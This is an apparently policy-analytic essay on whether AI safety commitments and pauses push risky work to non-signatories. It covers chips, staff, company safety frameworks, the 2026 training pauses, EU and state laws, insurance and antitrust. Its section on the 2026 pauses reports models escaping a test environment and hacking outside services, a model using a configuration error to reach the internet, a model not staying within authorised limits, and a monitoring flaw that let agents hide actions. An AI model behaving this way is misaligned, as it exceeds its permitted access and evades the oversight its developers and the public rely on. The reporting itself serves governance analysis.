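|---|---|---|
| Cost falls to a third each year | Catches up in 25 months | 13 months |
| Cost falls to a tenth each year | 12 months | 8 months |

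These times hold only if training keeps getting cheaper at the same rate after Alder stops. The cost may fall more slowly if Alder was the source of many of the improvements, or faster if Alder's researchers use the pause to publish methods that Elm can use. Followers can also improve a model without a large new training run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A promise that covered only the initial training would leave both signatories and outsiders free to continue that work.

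### Computing power that signatories stop using

A small share of a leader's chips can make a large difference to a small firm. Alder has 30 percent of the invented industry's computing power and Elm has 2 percent. If Alder paused a training run and leased a tenth of its chips to Elm, Elm would have 5 percent, two and a half times its earlier share. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed. On that assumption, Elm's research would go about 58 percent faster, and the extra work would be leakage. Losing a tenth of its chips would slow Alder's research by only about 5 percent once it resumed.

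But a leader that pauses one training run may have no chips to spare. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and they also need it to serve customers. A promise not to train a larger model would not limit either use. Alder might even use the freed chips to cut prices on its existing models and win customers from Elm, which could produce negative leakage.

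What happens to spare chips also depends on who owns them. A company with its own data centre can lease out spare capacity. One that rents from a cloud provider may have to keep paying for what it reserved and may not be allowed to let another firm use it. When the reservation ends, the provider can offer the chips to its next customer, even one that has signed no safety commitment. During a shortage, an outsider may be waiting for those chips. If chips are plentiful, it could have rented others anyway, so the pause adds little to what it can do.

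Export controls block some of this movement. Epoch AI says Chinese developers are short of chips because of American restrictions, though they may get more through smuggling or cloud rental. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips and of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Moonshot would have wanted more computing power whether or not American companies made safety commitments, so the accusation about chips, even if true, is not evidence of leakage.

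Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a developer leased chips to an outsider because a safety commitment had left them idle. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because leases are usually confidential and few commitments have required a company to leave chips unused. A cloud provider could compare its bookings before and after a pause to see how much of the released capacity went to non-signatories that had previously been unable to rent enough.

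### Staff, investment and acquisitions

When researchers change jobs, they take knowledge that their employer never published. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but pay generally draws people to the leading firms. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. A safety rule would have to be very unpopular with researchers to outweigh this pull.

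There is little evidence that safety rules have driven researchers to less careful companies, and some evidence of the opposite. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, criticised the company for neglecting safety and joined Anthropic. Amodei has also described new recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. But these are prominent cases, and a researcher who left because safety reviews were slow might not say so publicly. Companies could learn more by comparing departures from teams affected by a new rule with departures from other teams over the same months.

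Investment is even harder to interpret. Investors might move money from Alder to Elm because Alder promised to slow down, or they might back Elm because its latest model was good. A rise in Elm's funding after the agreement could have either cause. The extra money also wouldn't make Elm more dangerous immediately, since Elm would still have to find chips and staff.

A single deal can move a whole team between firms. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small American developer, and licensed its models. Both companies had signed the White House commitments, and the reasons for the deal were commercial, so it did not cause leakage. But if a non-signatory had hired the same people, the agreement would no longer have covered their work, without anyone breaking a promise. A takeover can also bring a new owner into an agreement, as when SpaceX replaced xAI on the list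 of signatories to the 2026 accord. Agreements could reduce uncertainty about takeovers by stating whether a buyer inherits the commitments.

### Do followers depend on the leaders?

A pause by the leaders could slow followers or help them catch up. Followers that rely on leaders' outputs and discoveries will soon have less to copy, as in Gan's model of a follower that relies on diffusion. Followers with enough chips and methods of their own will keep going and close the gap. It can be hard to tell which kind of follower a firm is. Moonshot, for example, has been accused of distilling Claude, which would make it more dependent on Anthropic, and of obtaining advanced chips, which would make it less dependent.

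The size of the gap is not enough to answer the question, because the gap narrows in either case. Suppose two firms, Alder and Elm, each gain 1 point a month on a capability index, and Elm is 8 points behind. If Alder stops for six months and Elm continues at the same pace, the gap narrows to 2 points.

|  | Elm's gain in six months | Gap at the end | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm depends on Alder's outputs | 3 points | 5 points | Negative |
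| Elm has its own chips and methods | 6 points | 2 points | None |
| Elm also obtains Alder's spare chips or staff | 9 points | Elm leads by 1 point | Positive |

We can tell these cases apart by comparing Elm's own speed with how fast it would have improved if Alder had not stopped. In the third case, only the 3 points beyond Elm's usual 6 are leakage.

Anthropic's crackdown on distillation could help test how important distillation was. If it was important, developers that had relied on Claude should improve more slowly afterwards than similar developers that had not, especially in skills that can be learned from Claude's answers. But if the distillers switched to Astra, they may not have lost much, and the test would understate distillation's importance. A cleaner test would need OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to tighten their defences at about the same time.

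Even then, the benchmarks may not be precise enough to detect the 3-point difference between the cases in the table. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's index score spans almost 11 points, from 148.4 to 159.3. Researchers would need results from many models, or a long pause. A few weeks would be too short, since a new model can take months to train and its developer may have collected the data for it before the pause.

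Training records would be more direct evidence, because an inspector could see in them how much of a follower's training data came from other companies' models and how many chips the follower used. The inspector could then ask the follower to train two small models, one with the copied data and one without, and compare the results. Developers that haven't signed any commitments have little reason to agree to this.

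## What happened when AI companies paused or loosened their own rules

Nobody has tried a long pause by all the leading developers, which would show much about how other firms respond. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work for days or weeks. Both companies had already rewritten their safety policies to account for less careful rivals. Outsiders can weaken an agreement through such policies even if no activity moves to them, as long as signatories relax their own rules in response.

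### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on severe risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Under the version of April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. But another developer might release an equally dangerous model without similar protections. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if:

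- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and
- OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

OpenAI reasons that a careless release by another company raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If Elm gives hackers the help they want, Alder's refusals may do little except inconvenience honest customers. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival.

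One weakness is that OpenAI promises only to stay more cautious than the careless developer, not to stay close to its own earlier standard. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all had this clause, and each allowed 5 more units of risky activity after a careless release by Elm. In the earlier example, total activity a year after the agreement was 190 units, so each firm could dismiss its own 5 units, less than 3 percent of the total, as not meaningful. Together they would undo 15 of the 70 units the agreement had saved. Elm's behaviour would have caused this increase, but it would not be leakage because it would happen inside the agreement.

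OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when this affects the result, so outsiders would find it hard to tell how often it does.

OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause to relax its safeguards against hacking, although it may already have grounds to. It released its first model with High hacking capability in February 2026. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, so one could have reached that level by September. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February.

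### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 made a firmer promise for cases where a model in training became capable enough to need stronger protection against theft before that protection was ready: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for the stricter set of safeguards.

Even this policy had a footnote under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

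Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the pledge to pause. It lists precautions that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The commitments Anthropic does make depend on what its rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and a clear lead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
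| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safety measures | To delay until it matches them |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It is in a close race with a careless rival | No promise to delay |

Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals, but a single careless rival with a highly capable model releases it from that promise. The promise therefore works like a minimum participation rule that requires everyone to join. Anthropic has promised nothing for a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation to hurry is probably greatest.

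Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two companies' policies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before lowering its own safeguards, so it must keep them if it cannot tell. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are behind. Without that evidence it is free to go ahead, and it accepts that it will often lack enough information.

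That freedom applies to delays, not to the safeguards Anthropic already had. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, although GovAI's initial reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". Anthropic therefore kept conduct commitments it could carry out alone and made its pace commitment conditional.

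Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the promises do not cover. Rivals cannot rely on Anthropic to pause in those situations, because it has said only that it would consider doing so.

### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument does not depend on leakage. Even if Elm did not change its behavior, the world might be less safe if Alder's good practices no longer influenced the industry. That depends on how much influence Alder has,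 and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, so the case does not show that a rival's careless release drove it to abandon a promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for its new policy: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard to meet alone. Ambiguous tests would have been a problem even if every rival had been careful. The strictest requirements called for government help as well as restraint by competitors. For example, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

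Critics put more weight on competition. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept the cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers whether Anthropic broke its promises by abandoning them.

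Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, supported the change with a different argument. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His point is still serious, because a strict promise gives a company a reason to interpret ambiguous test results in its own favor, a form of shirking that outsiders could hardly detect. Another remedy, which Gallagher favors, is to have independent bodies write the standards and check whether companies meet them.

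Companies can also claim exceptions to their own rules without blaming a rival. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI model host Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was also finding signs that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking capability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and was still holding back its largest planned run.

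Anthropic at first took a different position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training environments. The two statements are compatible because pausing some training environments is much narrower than pausing the company's most capable models.

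OpenAI stopped work again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| When | What stopped | What continued | Rivals' releases at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks between the July attack and 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Some other research, under tighter security | Possibly Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August) and xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
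| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash (21 August) |
| Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Lower-risk training | Probably some of the August releases above |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September) |

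OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. In November, Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

Shortly before the policy change in February, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. The pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a short time, at least when its own models have caused trouble. OpenAI had strong private reasons to stop, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. The chemical companies in Responsible Care similarly reduced accidents at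 their own plants but not the pollution that mostly harmed other people. Stopping for months over a danger that the whole industry shared would be harder for a company.

### What happened during the pauses

OpenAI may have used the chips intended for the paused training for other work. It moved safety research to its more secure systems first, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. In a newsletter about the slowdown, OpenAI announced that it had joined a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. It was therefore not reducing its long-term demand for computing power, but the announcement does not show whether it had spare computing power in August.

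OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version, so other companies that use the tool, including OpenAI's competitors, can benefit from the pause without having paused, a harmless case of free-riding.

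Outsiders could not fully check the improvements. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this.

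OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A rival that had paused to match OpenAI and relied on public announcements could have stayed paused for 22 days after OpenAI restarted, twice the length of OpenAI's own pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays make joint pauses harder to sustain.

### Why rivals' releases do not show leakage

The table does not show that Anthropic and Google took advantage of OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only two days after the pause began, apparently before OpenAI had announced the pause. A new model can take months to train, and its developer then has to test it and arrange for customers to use it, so Anthropic must have done nearly all of this work before the pause.

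Similarly, OpenAI announced its two-week August pause only on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Rivals had little opportunity to plan a response, although they may have heard rumours, and OpenAI had warned on 7 August that Astra might reach the Critical level. Even a rival that knew about the pause from the start could not have trained a new leading model in two weeks. At most, it could have released a nearly ready model sooner.

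A change in a release date would be better evidence than the release itself. If Google had moved its announcement of Gemini 4 Argon from November to September because OpenAI had stopped, the pause would have sped up the release of a powerful model. That would be especially worrying if Google had cut safety tests short to meet the new date. A rival might instead take longer over its tests because it was under less pressure to keep up. Either response could end in a release during the pause, so an observer would need to know the original schedule.

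The pauses were also too short to have a visible effect on the race. A developer gaining 1 point a month on a capability index would gain about 0.4 points in 11 days, while the uncertainty in Kimi K2.6's score spanned almost 11 points. OpenAI said the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That may well be true, but it would lose ground even if its rivals kept to their usual pace.

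There is also no good comparison group. The Hugging Face attack was in the news around the world, so it could have made other developers more careful whether or not OpenAI paused. Anthropic had also stopped some of its own training that summer. There are so few leading developers that researchers cannot find a similar group that had not heard of the attack and had no paused competitor.

OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September give no figures for customers who left, chips it released to others or staff who resigned. Those figures would help, but they would still need a baseline. A training pause alone gave customers little reason to leave, since it did not require OpenAI to withdraw the models they were using.

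The stricter safeguards on Astra are a more likely cause of displacement. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests did not sample real customers' requests, but people who are refused more often have more reason to try another company's model. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work at first. Researchers looking for leakage might therefore learn more from the weeks after Astra's release than from the pauses.

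Any leakage they found would be a response to one company's precautions, not to an agreement, because OpenAI acted alone in August and September, before the White House accord of 29 September. The result would still be useful, because a hacker whom Astra refuses has much the same alternatives whether OpenAI acts alone or under an agreement with some of its rivals.

### The dispute over pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about a week before the September pause began. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on ways to slow AI development.

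Amodei's proposal on conduct has advanced further than his proposal on pace. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Each company could do this without its rivals' agreement. A shared limit on pace would require them to agree on what to slow, by how much and how to check it, and competition law might restrict such an agreement. The executives' endorsements did not settle any of these questions.

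Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. If each company delays its own dangerous models, an agreement may seem to add little.

OpenAI's pauses partly support his view, since the company stopped twice without a shared limit. But a company acting alone tends to consider the danger to itself more than the danger to others, which is one reason the firms in Gan's three-firm race go faster than they would if they decided together. A shared limit is most useful when the harm would fall on the whole industry or the public, and when no firm has yet had an accident that forces it to stop.

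Other critics worry that a slowdown could hurt competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. Elm might reasonably suspect this if Alder, Birch and Cedar, already far ahead, asked the government to limit everyone's training. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would be easier to defend, because Elm could keep improving its models until they reached that level.

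Many opponents also argue that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model this is not inevitable, but at moderate levels of danger the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Altman and Amodei could therefore both sincerely prefer a slower pace and still keep racing because neither trusted the other to stop.

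## Laws and contracts that reach firms outside an agreement

A law could settle the doubt between Altman and Amodei by binding both their companies, and it could also bind Elm, which has promised nothing. Contracts can partly do the same when the chip suppliers, customers or insurers a developer needs insist on safety conditions. Both methods have gaps, because many laws exempt smaller developers and most suppliers have competitors that may not insist on the same conditions.

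### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk because of what the model can do or how many people use it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

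Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, have these duties too. They must find their own way to show that they comply and can expect more questions from the Commission. From August 2026, the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

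The EU AI Act does not apply to a company that keeps its model out of Europe. It applies to a foreign developer that publishes a powerful open-weight model for Europeans to download, but the European Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no European offices or sales. The Act also sets no limit on how fast a developer may advance, so it makes many commitments about conduct binding but none about pace.

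### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover almost the same companies. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including that of its affiliates.

|  | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
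|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

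Under all three laws, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. In *California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's copy of the California law, the legislature finds that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily but not all developers reported enough. The law therefore requires every large developer to do what some had only promised. Each company still chooses its own danger thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments.

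Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These rules are firmer than anything in the White House accord, but the developer still chooses its auditor, and the auditor checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote.

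The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent of a year's sales, whereas the European maximum would be $600 million. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine.

State laws can still have effects well beyond the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else. That seems right for companies like Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord but would have to comply if they trained models above the threshold.

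Congress could override the state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement against some of them. Neither measure is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's plans for AI as still unclear.

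### How a threshold leaves a fringe

Suppose Elm trained its network-hacking model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and earned $300 million last year. The model is as dangerous as Alder's, but Elm is below both American thresholds.

| Elm's training computation | Elm's revenue | Duties in the three states | Duties if Elm offers the model in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | $300 million | None | Systemic-risk duties |
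| 5 × 10²⁵ | $600 million | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | A short report on each new model, and incident reports | Systemic-risk duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | All duties, including audits in Illinois from 2028 | Systemic-risk duties |

The duties in the third row are weaker than they look because, in Illinois and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the fines for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident apply only to large frontier developers. Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue, which is a poor measure of its resources. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training and still not count as large because it has nothing to sell yet.

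New York's original law would have covered more of these firms. According to JD Supra, it applied to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, if their developer had spent over $100 million in total on such training. If Elm had distilled two models from Alder's best one at $60 million each, the law would have covered it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also has no clause on distillation, so the amended law would not cover Elm.

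Elm's customers may have no duties either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models fall outside the New York law. If Elm published its model's weights, another company could run the model for hackers without becoming a frontier developer.

A fixed threshold also covers less as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ in a year, and after that developers can reach it without crossing the threshold. Growth has the opposite effect, since Elm will cross the threshold if it triples its computing power and uses all of it for a bigger model.

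Lawmakers have widely copied the threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a failed Utah bill used the same two figures. The same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act applies only above 10²⁶ operations. Uniform rules are easier to follow, but they also exempt the same firms in every state that adopts them.

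### Whether to exempt small firms

The usual case for exempting smaller developers starts with cost. If full compliance cost $4 million a year, it would take 0.02 percent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $20 billion and 20 percent if it were $20 million. Such a burden could keep new firms out and leave customers with less choice. Smaller developers also tend to have weaker models, which can usually do less harm. California's legislature accepted this reasoning and wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier".

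The main argument against an exemption is that a developer's lag behind the leaders protects the public only briefly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leaders at hacking. That lag is shorter than the eighteen months Illinois allowed between the governor's signature and the first audits. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

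California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Computing power meets the first requirement fairly well, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. A law could therefore keep the computing threshold and add a test of hacking ability after training, with duties for the developer of any model that scored high enough. The Commission's power to add models below the European threshold works roughly this way.

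Such a test can be cheap. The AI Security Institute's long simulated attacks cost less than $100 each to run, although specialists must also design them and interpret the results. A reasonable compromise would excuse Elm from yearly audits and long reports but still require it to test a new model for a few severe dangers before release.

### Conditions from suppliers and customers

A cloud company could refuse to rent large numbers of chips to any developer that had not passed an outside safety test. Elm would then face a condition it had never agreed to, much as Amazon farmers did when soy traders refused their crops. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and can cut it off, while a chipmaker has less control once it has sold its chips. Neither can easily tell what a developer is using the chips for.

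The condition works only if the developer cannot get enough computing power elsewhere. Suppose that suppliers with 70 percent of the rental market impose it. A developer that needs 40 percent of the market for one training run cannot rent enough from the remaining suppliers, but Elm, which needs 2 percent, can. Supplier conditions may therefore restrain a large outsider such as Cedar better than a fringe firm. They do not affect models that people have already downloaded or developers with their own data centres.

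Suppliers may be outside an agreement too, as Microsoft and Amazon are outside the White House accord. Even Nvidia, which signed it, has not promised to refuse any customer. A supplier that was the only one to add conditions would lose business to competitors, so it has the same reason to hold back as a developer considering a safety commitment.

Large customers can also set conditions. A government or a bank could buy AI services only from developers that accept audits. In 2024, the White House similarly told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Access to such customers is the kind of members-only benefit that makes large agreements possible in Brau and Carraro's model. It would influence Elm if Elm wanted those customers, but Elm would lose nothing if it made its money from people whom Alder had turned away.

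### Insurance

Insurers can also set safety conditions, and they have a financial reason to check that firms meet them. Suppose Elm has assets of $50 million and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but Elm cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. Elm would not take a $2 million precaution that halved the risk, because the precaution would save it just $250,000, even though it would prevent $5 million of expected damage. An insurer that covered the whole $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year. It could offer to halve the price if Elm took the precaution, and Elm would accept.

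Elm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay millions to avoid a loss that would fall mostly on other people. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) likewise concludes that insurers could make AI developers more careful but probably will not without a carefully designed legal requirement. He adds that insurance can make firms less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. He also notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win business or encouraging superficial compliance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

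He recommends a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have good reason to insist on strict inspections. But a scheme limited to major developers would leave out Elm, whose small assets give it the weakest reason to be careful.

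### What competition law allows

Companies that agree among themselves to impose safety conditions or slow down may break antitrust law. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this more lenient test to qualifying joint ventures and to the development of standards.

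Alder, Birch and Cedar could therefore probably design a common hacking test or warn one another about attacks. Their antitrust risk would be lower if Elm could use the test on the same terms and each company still set its own prices and release dates. An agreement to refuse all business with firms that failed the test would be riskier, because it could look like a boycott of competitors. A law firm that Gan cites says even the regular standards meetings that the accord's signatories plan may raise antitrust concerns.

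A shared limit on pace is harder to defend, because it makes customers wait longer for better products. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a very similar claim.

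The firms might answer that they were limiting risky research, not prices or sales. Gan's model partly supports this distinction, because a common limit moves computing power from research to serving customers. But the model has no prices and cannot show that customers would be better off. Gan does not claim that it proves an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

American developers reportedly sought such an exemption in 2026. They do not appear to have obtained one by November, when Gan still treated antitrust as an open problem. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers and competitors could still sue. A limit set by Congress would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

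### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Large firms may welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, shows that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs, provided the measure raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's cost per unit. Suppose a compulsory audit costs every developer $4 million. Alder sells 100 million units a year and pays 4 cents per unit, while Elm sells 2 million and pays $2. If some small firms close or charge more, and Alder can then raise its price by 10 cents without losing sales, it earns an extra $10 million, or $6 million after paying for its audit.

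David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, made a political version of this argument in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to promote regulation that harmed start-ups. The cost argument also continues in the debate over state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

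The objection is weak against the three state laws as they stand, since they exempt small businesses from nearly everything and cover only developers that can afford a very large training run. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to complete 10²⁶ operations, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Even a $4 million audit would add about 3 percent to that cost, and Illinois requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

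The objection is stronger against private arrangements. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent computing power to other developers and build their own models, so each could use a safety condition to hold back a competitor. Established firms that write a standard together could choose tests that suit their own methods. A cap on everyone's training would preserve the leaders' advantage while the cap lasted. An independent body could reduce the first two dangers by writing the tests and applying them to every developer.

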